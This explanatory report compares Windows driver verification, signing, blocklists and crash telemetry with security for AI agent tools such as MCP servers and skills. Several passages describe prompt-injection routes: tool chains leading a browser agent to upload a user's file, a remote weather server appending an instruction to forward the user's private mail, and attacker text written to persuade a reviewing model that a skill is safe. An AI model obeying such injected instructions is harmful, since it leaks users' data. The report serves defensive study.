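| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 (83%) |
| Language model alone | 126 | 64 (51%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 (37%) |
| Semgrep, a rule-based analyser | 141 | 27 (19%) |
| Cisco's scanner, comparing code with descriptions | 2 | 0 |

Of the 20 reports about chains, 19 were correct. The researchers then ran only the last tool in each of these 19 chains, and none of the attacks worked. The attacks therefore needed the earlier tools, at least under the conditions tested.

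In one chain, a browser tool opened an attacker's website, a second tool clicked the site's button for choosing a file, and a third uploaded a sensitive file from the user's machine. The vendor first considered the report out of scope but fixed the problem about two weeks later. A reviewer checking each tool separately would probably have missed the problem, since opening pages, clicking and uploading files are all normal browser actions.

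SCAN-MCP's reports were usually right, but it missed 43 of the 70 confirmed flaws that AI-Infra-Guard found. With some of its filters removed, SCAN-MCP found 44 more real flaws, but the number of reports rose from 150 to 519. It also does not look for chains that cross between servers, although an agent often uses several servers at once.

### How common the flaws are

These studies suggest very different rates. VIPER-MCP found about one new vulnerability per 376 repositories, while Zha and colleagues confirmed 124 reports on 100 servers.

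Much of the gap comes from what each study counted. Sun and colleagues looked for three types of flaw and excluded tools designed to run commands. Zha and colleagues included more types, such as overly broad access to files, and counted a tool that ran any command without restriction as a flaw. Their analyst also called the tools directly, whereas VIPER-MCP had to get an agent to call them.

The 83% confirmation rate does not establish that the 27,123 reports represent over 22,000 real flaws. Some reports may describe the same defect, and the sample provides little evidence about large servers. Servers with at least 50 tools produced 31% of all chain reports, but none of the 20 chain reports that the researchers checked.

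Public records contain far fewer cases. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 119 entries in CVE, the main public catalogue of security flaws, and found that only 24 were MCP vulnerabilities. Most involved running commands or reaching files outside the permitted folder. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) also searched GitHub projects and found 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Both collections date from February 2026. They include only flaws that people had found and disclosed, so they can't establish how many servers are safe.

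### What has no formal rule

SDV could prove facts about lock use because a state machine defines exactly what counts as a mistake. Some properties of agent tools can be defined almost as clearly.

| Question about a tool | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|
| Can an argument reach a command without a check? | Yes, by tracing the data |
| Does the tool contact addresses it has not declared? | Largely, if it has a list of permitted addresses |
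| Do its arguments and results match its schema? | Yes |
| Does its description match its code? | Only after someone interprets the description |
| Will its description mislead a model? | No formal rule exists |

Schema errors are a practical problem as well as a security one. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) records 16 issues in which developers had declared or registered a tool incorrectly and seven in which data had the wrong structure or format. A scanner can check for undeclared network use when it has a precise list to compare with the code, such as the manifests that AgentBound generates.

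A description in ordinary English is harder to compare with code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, define a tool as inconsistent if

Φ<sub>claim</sub> ≠ Φ<sub>act</sub> or Ψ<sub>act</sub> ⊈ Ψ<sub>claim</sub>

Here Φ is what the tool does and Ψ is the set of its side effects, and each has a version given in the description and a version that actually occurs. A tool therefore fails if it does something other than what its description says, or has a side effect the description omits. For example, a weather tool fails if it also records which cities the user asks about and its description leaves this out.

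The formula is precise, but applying it requires identifying the claims in a tool's description. Shi and colleagues used a language model for this. Because a model's answers tend to favor whatever the question suggests, the researchers asked the model once whether the description and code matched and once whether they differed. If the answers conflicted, they had it compare the reasons for both and choose one. This method flagged 9.93% of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers as inconsistent, most often because the description overstated what the code does.

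How much mismatch counts as inconsistency is partly a matter of judgement. At that rate, about 75 of the 754 tools (10%) on Zha and colleagues' 100 servers would be inconsistent. Cisco's scanner, which made a similar comparison, reported two, and both were false alarms.

An accurate description can also be dangerous. In the search tool attack, the description includes a request for an API key and the code accepts one, so the tool may pass a consistency check. Whether the attack works depends on the model, the user's request and the rest of the context, none of which appears in the tool's code.

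### AI models as reviewers

No fixed rule can identify a misleading instruction, so many scanners use a language model to assess instructions. Skills are the hardest case because they consist mainly of instructions. *SkillsMetric* (Zhang, 2026) lists 16 types of attack through skills. Eight are in the code, four involve the surrounding system, and four depend on the meaning of the text.

Simple pattern matching produces too many false alarms to be useful. *SkillGate* (2026) tested scanners on 1,650 skill files, of which 150 were malicious. ClawVet wrongly flagged 756 of the 1,500 harmless files, and SkillScanner wrongly flagged 261 at its best setting. Harmless skills often mention passwords, keys or commands, and the scanners flagged them for these words.

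Adding a language model helps only if the scanner uses the model's verdicts well. SkillScanner did slightly worse overall when it sent every file to a model, because it combined the model's verdict with its own cautious severity score. SkillGate used the same model but relied on the model's verdict, and it performed best in the test with a third as many model calls.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (November 2026) shows how much the evidence matters in detecting malicious skills. Cisco's skill scanner caught 91% of malicious skills but also flagged 55% of harmless ones. With a small language model added, it caught 85% of malicious skills and flagged 67% of harmless ones. The researchers then gave a reviewing model different kinds of evidence. When it read only the skill, it raised 21 false alarms. Adding static analysis results reduced these to three, but the model caught only 35% of malicious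 skills. Adding a record of what happened when the skill ran was more useful. With both that record and the static analysis results, the model caught 85% of malicious skills and raised five false alarms.

Even a scanner that wrongly flags only 8% of harmless skills may raise too many false alarms for a large marketplace. Suppose 1% of 10,000 skills are malicious and the scanner catches 85% of them. It would flag 85 malicious skills and 792 harmless ones, so about nine in ten warnings would be false.

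Stronger models will probably improve these results. Zha and colleagues tested Grok-4-fast on its own, and the model added to Cisco's skill scanner had only eight billion parameters, so neither result shows what the best current models can do. But a reviewing model has to read the attacker's text, which may be written to persuade it that the skill is safe. Its approval is therefore useful evidence, but not a proof like SDV's.

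### Remote servers

All the code-based methods need the tool's source code or a copy of the program, so they can't be used on many of the servers that are available only remotely. Users and marketplaces can read these servers' descriptions and send them requests, but they usually can't inspect their code.

Security researchers can test such servers from outside. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tests servers on the public internet for ten categories of vulnerability. Most earlier large studies analysed source code or registry entries, so they could not show how deployed servers behaved.

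Testing a server from outside is likely to miss many flaws. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, MCPSafetyScanner, which probes a running server without guidance from its code, found only 36% of the vulnerable servers. It often failed to reach the faulty code. A malicious operator could also make a server behave well during a test but differently for a particular user.

A passing scan of a tool on a remote server can become outdated without warning, because the server's operator can change the program at any time. Windows can check that the driver file on a machine is the one that passed the test, but the user of a remote server has no file to check.

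## Signing and admission of drivers and agent tools

Windows recognises approved drivers by their digital signatures, which it has required for kernel drivers since the 64-bit version of Windows Vista. Registries of agent tools also have to decide what to admit, but most have less information about their publishers than Microsoft has about driver publishers.

### What a signature proves

To sign a driver, the signer computes its hash, a short value that in practice differs for every file. The signer then combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. Anyone can check the resulting signature with the matching public key. A certificate from an organisation that Windows trusts links that key to a name.

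Before loading the driver, Windows computes the hash again. If a single bit of the file has changed, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed the file and that it has not changed since.

A signed file can still be unsafe, because a company can sign a faulty driver and anyone who steals the company's key can sign files in its name. The value of a signature depends on what the signer checked beforehand and how well they protected the key.

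### The cross-signing programme

For years, Windows trusted driver signatures from a programme that offered "zero assurances" about the security or compatibility of the code. *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026) describes this cross-signing programme, which Microsoft introduced in the early 2000s. Outside certificate authorities issued certificates to driver makers, and some vetted the companies more carefully than others. Driver makers kept their own private keys, which led to abuse and theft.

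Signing still made attacks harder. According to Trend Micro's *The Evolution of Windows Kernel Threats*, the security mechanisms in newer versions of Windows reduced the number of kernel rootkits (malware that hides in the kernel) and helped investigators trace malicious code to the people who wrote it. Attackers then looked for ways around the signature check, such as using a legitimate signed driver that had a flaw.

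Microsoft ended the programme in 2021, and all of its certificates have since expired. Windows still trusted many of the drivers signed with them, because people's hardware and applications needed those drivers. Microsoft didn't remove this default trust until April 2026.

### The April 2026 rollout

Under the new policy, Windows loads drivers that have passed Microsoft's certification programme, plus older cross-signed drivers on an allow list. Microsoft built the list from two years of usage data, including billions of driver-load records from Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025. Such data can show which drivers people depend on, but not whether they have undiscovered flaws.

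The policy covers Windows 11 from version 24H2 and Windows Server 2025. To avoid disabling hardware without warning, each machine starts in evaluation mode:

1. Windows lets the older drivers load as before, but records any that the new policy would block.
2. It counts the machine's hours of use and its restarts. At launch, the requirement was 100 hours, with three restarts on Windows 11 or two on Windows Server.
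3. If a driver loads that the policy would block, Windows sets both counts back to zero.
4. Once the machine meets both requirements without such a driver, Windows starts to enforce the policy.

The restarts matter because some drivers load only when the machine starts. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* now lists a requirement of 250 hours, up from 100. For a computer in use 40 hours a week, this extends the evaluation from two and a half weeks to just over six, so it is more likely to cover a device that someone uses once a month.

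The reset protects people who need an old driver, but their machines may never get the new protection. Malware that loads an untrusted cross-signed driver during the evaluation would also restart the count.

Once Windows enforces the policy, an ordinary user can't exempt a single driver and has to turn off the whole policy. Turning it off used to require disabling Secure Boot, which checks the software a computer starts with. Since the July 2026 update, an administrator can do it with one command and a restart. This helps someone whose printer has stopped working, but an attacker with administrator rights could presumably run the same command.

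### Certification and private drivers

A driver maker that wants Microsoft's signature first registers with an Extended Validation certificate, which requires a stricter identity check. It then runs Microsoft's Hardware Lab Kit tests for its type of device and submits the results with the driver. Microsoft scans the driver for malware and signs it if it passes. The maker can then distribute the signed driver through Windows Update or its own website.

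The main improvement over cross-signing is that Microsoft keeps the signing key. An attacker who breaks into a driver maker can no longer just sign a malicious driver there, but must also get it through Microsoft's checks.

In November 2025, Microsoft announced many new certification tests and mandatory compiler safeguards for kernel drivers. Since April 2025, antivirus companies have had to meet additional requirements to keep their signing rights. Certification still can't cover everything a driver will encounter. For example, CrowdStrike's certified driver crashed in July 2024 after reading a faulty update file.

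Waxman describes an exception for organisations that cannot submit their drivers because the drivers are confidential or for internal use only. Such an organisation can write a policy that names its own trusted signers, but it must sign the policy with a key registered in the machine's Secure Boot settings. The exception therefore works only on machines whose Secure Boot settings the organisation controls.

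### Attacks with signed drivers

In a "bring your own vulnerable driver" attack, malware that already has administrator rights installs an old copy of a legitimate driver with a known flaw. Windows loads it because the signature is valid. The malware then uses the flaw to do something Windows forbids even to administrators, such as shutting down protected security software. The driver's maker may have fixed the flaw years ago, but the fix doesn't invalidate the old file's signature.

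ESET's *EDR killers explained* examines almost 90 tools that attackers use to disable security software, and finds that exploiting vulnerable drivers is the dominant technique. VPNCentral's *Ransomware gangs now use more EDR killers that do not rely on* cites ESET's finding that 54 of these tools abused a total of 35 vulnerable drivers. Blocking one driver can therefore disable more than one tool. But some of the other tools don't need a driver, so stricter driver signing would not stop them.

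In *Unveiling BYOVD Threats*, Monzani, Parata and colleagues (2026) looked for vulnerable drivers that nobody had reported. They collected 8,779 programs linked to 773 signed drivers and ran each program for two minutes in a sandbox that records kernel activity. Among the 611 drivers not already known to be vulnerable, 48 showed suspicious behaviour. The researchers confirmed seven as vulnerable and reported them.

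The paper calls all 8,779 programs malware, which is probably too broad. Fewer than six antivirus engines had flagged 5,530 of them, and the researchers describe these as potentially benign. Only 2,883 of the programs loaded a driver during the test, and 224 of the 773 drivers loaded. The study is therefore good evidence that unreported vulnerable drivers exist, but it doesn't show how common the attacks are.

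Attackers have also obtained Microsoft's own signature for malicious drivers, which Monzani and colleagues consider riskier for the attackers than abusing a legitimate driver. Malicious and legitimate drivers are not always easy to tell apart. One signed driver in the study was explicitly designed to end protected processes, but the researchers could not tell whether its developer had meant it for attacks.

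### The vulnerable-driver blocklist

Finding a flaw in a driver does not invalidate its signature, so Microsoft also keeps a blocklist of vulnerable drivers, which Windows 11 enforces by default. When Monzani and colleagues collected their data, the blocklist contained 420 unique driver hashes, compared with 1,805 drivers in LOLDrivers, a catalogue that security researchers maintain.

The real gap is probably smaller. After the researchers combined the two lists and removed drivers that were unsigned or did not suit modern Windows, 917 remained. Microsoft can also block a range of versions with one rule, and a count of hashes does not reflect this. But some omissions are hard to explain. The list lacked an old Microsoft driver with a flaw that had been public since 2010. As of July 2025, the researchers had not heard from Microsoft or the other companies about the seven drivers they had reported.

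Blocking a driver can break software that people rely on, which is one reason for caution. On 14 April 2026, Windows began to block vulnerable versions of `psmounterex.sys`, a driver that some backup programs use to open a backup as if it were a disk. The flaw's CVE number was assigned in 2023, more than two years before the block.

According to Microsoft's *April 2026 Windows security updates introduce protections to known vulnerable kernel drivers*, the affected programs might still create backups, but users could get errors when browsing or restoring them. Some users may therefore have discovered the problem only after losing files. Microsoft kept the driver on the list and told users to update their backup software. Rolling back to an earlier driver, a common fix for a bad update, would not have helped because the older versions were vulnerable.

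### Who can publish an agent tool

According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the official MCP registry requires publishers to use GitHub, a domain's DNS records or a web server to prove that they own the namespace they publish under. The registry holds information about servers but not their code, and it relies on others to scan the code.

Antanavicius, a member of the registry project, said in Socket's *Official MCP Metaregistry* that the team had put off source-code scanning and protection against tool poisoning until after the first version. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* calls the registry "quite permissive". The maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers.

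A registry entry is therefore like a cross-signed driver, since it gives some evidence of who published a server but no assurance about what the server does. Proof of ownership also doesn't prevent confusing names. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, gives the example of `google-drive-connector` and `google_drive_connector`. It recommends that registries tie each server's identity to a cryptographic key, which clients would check before connecting. This would stop an attacker from impersonating an existing server, but the owner of a similar name could also have a valid key.

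In 2025, Song and colleagues submitted a plainly malicious test server to three other marketplaces, Smithery, MCP.so and Glama. All three accepted it, and Glama labelled it "safe to use". One submission per marketplace is too few to estimate how often they accept malicious servers, and they may have improved since.

The preview of Windows's own registry of MCP servers is closer to the driver model. By default, Microsoft requires the servers it lists to be properly packaged and signed and to declare the capabilities they need. Its principles for agents also require signatures to be revocable. In one respect this is stricter than driver signing, because Windows can use the declared capabilities to contain the server, while a signature doesn't limit what a driver can do once it has loaded. Developers can relax the checks in a special mode to test unfinished servers.

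A registry can refuse only what people submit to it, and an agent that has a server's address can connect without consulting any registry. In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* confirmed about 640 active MCP servers on the public internet, and it cites an estimate of over 21,000 MCP-related endpoints.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

The clearest record of malicious agent tools comes from ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2 February 2026) reported that the company's scanner had analysed more than 3,016 skills and that hundreds had malicious characteristics. Some of these had only careless flaws, such as passwords in the code or excessive permissions. Others were deliberate attacks, including all 314 skills that VirusTotal had analysed from one publisher, hightower6eu.

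One of these skills claimed to provide data from Yahoo Finance. The package contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it, but VirusTotal described its workflow as the malware. The instructions required users to download and run a program from elsewhere before using the skill. On a Mac, that program was a variant of Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

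A signature would have been little help here, because it would have shown that the instructions were unchanged since the attacker wrote them but would not have covered the program they pointed to. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* describes 40 more skills that sent users to one outside website. The operator of such a site can replace the download at any time without changing the skill.

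Publishing on ClawHub required only a skill file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). By 5 February, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, which nobody could have distinguished in advance from the accounts of honest new publishers.

The attackers also inflated their skills' download counts and ratings so that they appeared above legitimate skills. This is a problem for any marketplace that wants to base an allow list on popularity, as Microsoft did for drivers. Microsoft's data came from machines that had loaded the drivers, which is harder to fake than a download count.

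### How many tools are malicious

Several studies have counted malicious skills, with very different results. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started with 98,380 skills from two sites that index public code. Pattern matching and a language model selected 4,287 suspicious ones, which the researchers ran in containers with fake passwords and keys as bait. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and a manual review confirmed 157 as malicious.

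*MalSkills* (2026) covers about 150,000 skills from seven registries. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a copy of ClawHub from April and cites an earlier ClawHub audit by the firm Koi Security.

| Study | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
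| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% |
| Koi Security | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |

Much of the difference probably depends on whether a sample includes a few very active attackers. Two publishers, one of them hightower6eu, accounted for 552 of the 627 malicious skills Zhao and colleagues confirmed. A single attacker was behind 54% of those Liu and colleagues found. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, also concludes that they reflect a few large campaigns. The share of malicious skills is therefore a poor guide to the number of attackers or to a typical user's risk.

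The studies also counted differently. Liu and colleagues ran each skill for at most 60 seconds, so they could have missed attacks that wait longer. *Technical Report* (2026) confirms 76 malicious skills but describes this as an undercount, because the researchers did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged. It also counts copies under new names as separate skills. The same skills can appear in several studies, so adding the totals would count some of them more than once.

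There seems to be no reliable count of malicious MCP servers. Chu reports that a large study identified 47 on public registries, but the study Chu cites, by Liu and colleagues, examined skills and explicitly excluded MCP servers, so it cannot support that figure. The flaws described in earlier sections do not provide a count either, since a vulnerable server is not necessarily malicious.

Chu's references describe `postmark-mcp` as the first documented malicious MCP server in the wild. The npm package secretly copied outgoing emails to an attacker.

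### Scanning and removal

ClawHub responded to the February attacks by working with VirusTotal. ClawHub computes a hash of every uploaded skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database (Verma, 2026, *OpenClaw Turns to VirusTotal After Malicious Skills Expose Agent Security Gaps*). If the skill is new, VirusTotal scans it. ClawHub automatically approves skills that the scan marks as safe and adds a warning to suspicious ones.

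A registry's approval is weak evidence that a skill is safe. Of the 400 malicious skills that *MalSkills* confirmed, 262 were in three registries, including ClawHub, that already claimed to run security checks. These figures don't show how many skills the checks had stopped.

A few publishers uploaded most of the malicious skills, so removing a publisher can be more effective than judging skills one at a time. Banning two accounts would have removed 88% of the malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues found. But attackers can open new accounts and upload the same skills again, as *Technical Report* documents. An identity check that takes time or money, like the one for driver makers, would make this harder, but it would also discourage some hobbyists who publish useful tools for free.

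Marketplaces remove malicious skills once they know about them. The registries deleted all 157 that Liu and colleagues reported, and by 15 July 2026 only 23 of Zhao and colleagues' 627 were still identifiable on ClawHub. But removal can be slow. The April copy of ClawHub still contained 354 skills from hightower6eu, eleven weeks after VirusTotal named that account. Some of these may have been archived copies, because ClawHub also stores skills in a public GitHub repository.

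Removing a skill from a marketplace also does not protect people who have already installed it. The Windows blocklist is stronger here because it stops a driver from loading even on machines that already have it. The nearest equivalent for agents is a set of plug-ins that VirusTotal (2026) described in June. They can block files inside the agent, but only if the user turns blocking on and the file exactly matches one that VirusTotal has already flagged. If an attacker changes a single character, the file's hash changes and it no longer matches. If the plug-in cannot reach VirusTotal, the agent continues without the check by default.

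### Changes after approval

A user can avoid unexpected updates by pinning a tool, which means accepting only one exact version or hash. This works well for local packages. The malicious code in `postmark-mcp` arrived in version 1.0.16, so anyone who had pinned an earlier version would not have received it. But a pinned tool also doesn't get security fixes until someone reviews and accepts a new version.

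Pinning a tool keeps its file the same, but what the tool does can still change. *MalSkillBench* describes a skill that needed to run only once. After that, every new agent session downloaded and ran code from the attacker, even if the user never used the skill again. The attacker could change this code at any time without changing the skill's hash.

Even a skill that downloads nothing can behave differently from day to day, because the model chooses the tool calls at run time. For this reason, Chu argues that package signing is incomplete for agents and proposes an inventory that also lists the model, the prompts and the connected tool servers.

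| Tool | What a signature or hash can fix | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Windows driver | The file that the kernel loads | Data and settings that the driver reads |
| Local MCP server | The installed package, and its dependencies if the user pins them too | Anything it downloads, and the online services it uses |
| Skill | Its instructions and scripts | Linked websites, and how the model follows the instructions |
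| Remote MCP server | A saved copy of its tool descriptions | The program, and everything it returns |

Remote servers are the hardest case, and about half of the servers in the official MCP registry are available only remotely. Suppose a registry approves a remote weather server, and a careful user saves a hash of its tool descriptions:

1. A month later, the operator installs a new program on the server. The web address stays the same.
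2. The agent connects. The server's web certificate proves that the agent has reached the right domain, but not which program is running there.
3. The agent requests the tool descriptions. They have not changed, so the hash still matches.
4. The agent asks for a forecast. The new program returns one, followed by an instruction to forward the user's private mail.

If the operator had changed the description, its hash would no longer have matched. But no one can save a hash of the correct forecast in advance, because the forecast is supposed to change. The operator could sign each forecast, but the signature would prove only that the operator had sent the text, including the malicious instruction.

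Some processors can produce a signed statement of which program they are running. Chu suggests using such hardware to verify the actions of agents. It could also let an agent refuse a remote server whose program had changed since its review. The server's operator would have to support this, and every legitimate update would need another review. The check would not stop an approved program from passing on an attacker's text from another source, such as a compromised weather service.

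## Crash telemetry from a billion Windows machines

Microsoft approves a driver before most people use it, so approval can miss faults that appear only on certain machines. In 2005, hardware makers released an average of 25 new Windows drivers and 100 revised ones every day, and nobody could test them all on every kind of computer. Microsoft also collects failure reports from users' computers through Windows Error Reporting (WER).

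*Debugging in the (Very) Large* (2009), by Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, describes the service's first ten years. The service began in 1999 as two tools combined. The Windows team's tool examined a copy of a crashed computer's memory to find the likely cause, and the Office team's tool sent a small part of a crashed program's memory to Microsoft. By 2009 about a billion computers ran the reporting software, and more than 700 other companies used the reports to improve their own products.

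In the researchers' terms, an error is a single event in which a program misbehaves, and a bug is the mistake in the code that causes it. One bug can cause millions of errors. Programmers need details of only a few of those errors, plus a count of how often the bug occurs. WER therefore sorts reports into buckets. Ideally, each bucket contains all the reports of one bug and no others.

### From a crash to a label

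WER creates a report when Windows detects a failure, such as a program that causes an exception it does not handle or does not respond to user input for five seconds. A kernel crash takes longer to report because the kernel has stopped, so Windows saves a copy of memory to disk as it halts and creates the report when it finds the copy at the next start.

The computer then labels the report using only information it already has. For an ordinary program crash, the label contains the name, version and build time of both the program and the module where the crash occurred. A module is a file of code, such as a plug-in or a shared library. The label also gives the failed instruction's offset, or distance from the start of the module.

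If a photo editor crashes at offset 4,210 in version 2.1 of a plug-in, any other computer where the same versions fail at the same instruction will produce an identical label. Microsoft can measure how common the failure is by counting labels, without looking at any computer's memory.

In a sample of 300 million reports that formed 25 million buckets, the offset accounted for 68% of the buckets. But a detailed label can split one bug across many buckets. For example, when a program tries to use a module that Windows has already removed from memory, the resulting crashes can occur at many different addresses. WER has a special rule that groups these crashes together.

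### What the computer sends

If the user agrees to send the report, the computer contacts Microsoft in up to four stages:

1. It sends the label. If Microsoft already has enough data about that bucket, the exchange ends here, as it does for over 90% of reports.
2. It asks which additional data Microsoft wants.
3. It collects the data in a compressed file and sends it.
4. It confirms that it has finished and asks whether a solution exists.

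The first stage requires little work from Microsoft's servers. The computer requests a fixed web page, and WER counts these requests once a day from the web servers' logs. When a programmer wants more data about a bucket, WER deletes that bucket's page, so the next computer to request it continues to the second stage. With this design, about 60 servers could handle over 100 million reports a day.

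The additional data usually starts with a minidump, a small extract of memory and processor state. It contains the processor's registers, a list of loaded modules, and each thread's stack, which records the function calls that led to the current instruction. It also includes 256 bytes of code around that instruction, and the servers can use the module list to look up the rest.

WER collects data sparingly except for kernel crashes, where the computer sends a minidump for every crash the user agrees to report. For other buckets, WER by default tries to collect three memory dumps every 30 days. Some bugs need many more, and one team collected 100,000 dumps to investigate a set of hangs in its program. Programmers can also request log files, settings or a full copy of memory, or switch on extra checks for the next time a driver starts.

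This gradual approach was a problem on Windows XP because it saved only a minidump after a kernel crash. If programmers needed more data, they had to change the computer's settings and wait for the same crash to happen again on that computer, which it might never do. Windows Vista saved all of the kernel's memory first and extracted the minidump from it, so the rest was still available if Microsoft asked for it.

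### How the servers choose a suspect

The function that was running at the moment of a crash is often innocent. `memcpy`, for example, copies data from one address to another, and it crashes if the calling function gives it a bad address. Microsoft's analysis program therefore looks through the stack for the function most likely to be at fault, using these priorities:

| Code on the stack | Priority |
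|---|---|
| Functions that are never the root cause, such as `memcpy` | 0 |
| Core of the operating system, such as the kernel | 1 |
| Core drivers | 2 |
| Other operating-system code | 3 |
| Most other code | 4 |
| Code known to have triggered the error, such as a function whose own internal check failed | 5 |

The program starts with the most recent call and works backwards. It selects the function with the highest priority, or the most recent one if several share that priority. Suppose the kernel calls another company's network driver, which calls `memcpy` with a bad address. `memcpy` has priority 0, the driver 4 and the kernel 1, so the report goes into a bucket for the driver.

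Blaming the driver first is a sensible guess, because the kernel runs on every machine and most of its common bugs should already have been found. But the ranking also treats other companies' code as more suspect. If the kernel had given the driver the bad address, the driver would still get the blame until someone looked more closely.

The stack search is central to a set of about 500 rules, and Microsoft was adding roughly one a week. Other rules set aside crashes that programmers cannot usefully debug. The servers compare the code in a minidump with Microsoft's archived copy, and if a single bit differs, the computer probably has faulty memory. They also look for known malware, outdated drivers and processors that users have set to run above their rated speed.

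If programmers have already fixed the bug, WER can send the user to a web page with an update or a workaround. In 2009, 47% of kernel crash reports led to a software update, which suggests that many users had problems someone had already solved. Of the more than 700 other companies that used WER, only 175 had registered any solutions.

### A driver on 96% of the crashing machines

The stack search cannot find code that is no longer on the stack, such as a driver that damaged the kernel's data earlier and then finished normally.

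A later journal version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large* describes one such case. Microsoft began to receive many reports of bad pointers in event tracing, the part of Windows that records system activity for diagnosis. The fault appeared from the minidumps to be in Microsoft's own code. But each minidump also listed the other modules in memory, and 96% of the crashing computers were running one particular driver from another company, a far higher share than in all other error reports. Microsoft contacted the company, which found a memory-corruption bug in the driver.

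The researchers do not give the driver's normal share, so suppose that 20% of all computers had it. Among 100,000 computers, of which 1,000 crashed in this way, the numbers would be:

| | With the driver | Without the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Computers that crashed | 960 | 40 |
| Share that crashed | 4.8% | 0.05% |

The driver is 96 / 20 = 4.8 times as common among the crashing computers as among all computers. That ratio understates the link, because it could not exceed 5 even if every crashing computer had the driver. Comparing the two groups' crash rates is more informative:

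(0.96 / 0.20) / (0.04 / 0.80) = 4.8 / 0.05 = 96

A computer with the driver is therefore 96 times as likely to crash this way as one without it. (The match with the 96% in the original case is a coincidence.) If the driver had nothing to do with the crashes, about 200 of the 1,000 crashing computers would have it, and chance would rarely move that number below 175 or above 225.

So chance is an implausible explanation, but the numbers alone can't prove the driver was at fault. For instance, it might have come preinstalled on a laptop model whose faulty memory caused the crashes. An analyst could check this by comparing crash rates on laptops of that model with and without the driver. In the real case, the company settled the question by finding the bug.

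Microsoft's comparison group is also imperfect because it consisted of computers that had reported other errors, rather than working computers. If the driver had also caused many other kinds of crash, it would have been unusually common in the comparison group and would have looked less suspicious than it should have.

Smaller differences need more caution because an analyst may compare thousands of drivers at once. An analyst who tested all 35,000 drivers in use on Windows XP desktops, with a 5% false-positive rate, would flag about 1,750 harmless ones. A difference as large as the one above would still stand out.

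The same method has revealed faults that occurred only when modules from several companies were present together, and others that came from a particular model of hard disk. Programmers can also use the collection of memory dumps to test an idea. One programmer investigating a lock in Windows wrote a query to identify which thread held it, then ran the query on 10,000 dumps to see how often the answer was the same. This work led to a bug fix.

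### Evidence that the reports led to better software

WER found bugs that other methods had missed. Before the release of Windows Vista, Microsoft's programmers fixed over 100,000 bugs they had found with static analysis and model checking, the same family of methods as Static Driver Verifier. WER then helped them find and fix over 5,000 more in test versions of Vista. The static tools found bugs before any user did, but some of those bugs might never have caused a failure in practice, whereas every bug WER found already had.

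The service is especially useful for rare failures. In a test version of MSN Explorer with 3.6 million users, fewer than 0.18% had two or more failures within 30 days. A programmer watching a few computers would probably have learned nothing, but that percentage still represents at most about 6,500 people. Early on, WER led programmers to bugs in Windows NT and Office that were more than five years old and had occurred too rarely to isolate in a laboratory.

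Counting reports also helps programmers decide which bugs to fix first. Microsoft tested Office 2010 on 9,000 of its own users before giving a preview to customers. For each of the four main programs, the most common buckets accounted for a quarter of all reports but less than 1% of all buckets, while the rarest accounted for another quarter of reports and 88% to 93% of buckets. Within about three weeks, programmers had fixed bugs responsible for over 22% of the reports. That pace can't last, because each remaining bug affects fewer people.

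Programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to fix a bug reported by WER as one reported directly by a person. Glerum and colleagues say this is because WER records what was happening inside the computer, while people describe symptoms. They are probably right, but programmers also knew how common each WER bug was and worked on the most common ones first, which may explain part of the difference.

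One maker of kernel-mode software started using WER in May 2007. Within 30 days it had dealt with the 20 most frequently reported problems in its code, and within five months its share of all Windows kernel crashes had fallen from 7.6% to 3.8%. If the number of other crashes stayed the same, the company's own crashes fell by about 52%. Its share could also have fallen because other companies' drivers got worse, but the paper doesn't give the totals needed to check.

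The evidence for drivers in general is weaker. Glerum and colleagues compared Windows XP crashes for each class of driver in March of 2004, 2005 and 2006. They could not compare the raw numbers of reports, so they divided each count by the number of crashes from hardware failures in the same period. By this measure, every class except antivirus and storage drivers improved each year.

The comparison is valid only if hardware failed at a steady rate, which the researchers say they cannot prove. It also lacks a control group of similar drivers whose makers did not use WER. Driver makers had other reasons to improve over those two years, including better testing tools, so the trend does not show how much of the improvement came from the reports.

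Most driver makers release a driver with a device and afterwards mainly correct its errors, so it tends to become more reliable. But antivirus companies constantly rewrite their drivers to keep up with new threats, and each change can introduce new bugs. Glerum and colleagues could not explain why storage driver crashes increased between 2005 and 2006.

A hardware fault in 2007 gives clearer evidence of cause and effect. WER began to receive crash reports from computers with a particular processor. The processor's maker had already documented the fault but had not realised how often it occurred. Ten days after the reports began, the maker released a fix through Windows Update, and within two days the number of reports fell to 20% of its peak. Few other explanations would fit such a sudden drop.

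### Missing reports

WER receives reports only of failures that users agree to report. The consent request defaulted to "no", so users had to opt in. Glerum and colleagues estimate from measurements on over 100,000 computers that users submitted 40% to 50% of reports on Windows XP and 70% to 80% on Vista, which let them agree once to all future reports.

A change in the share of failures that users report can look like a change in reliability. If that share rises from 45% to 75%, Microsoft receives two-thirds more reports even if computers crash as often as before. Vista also reported kinds of failure that XP had ignored. For these reasons, total reports increased with Vista, even though the researchers found that errors per user continued to fall.

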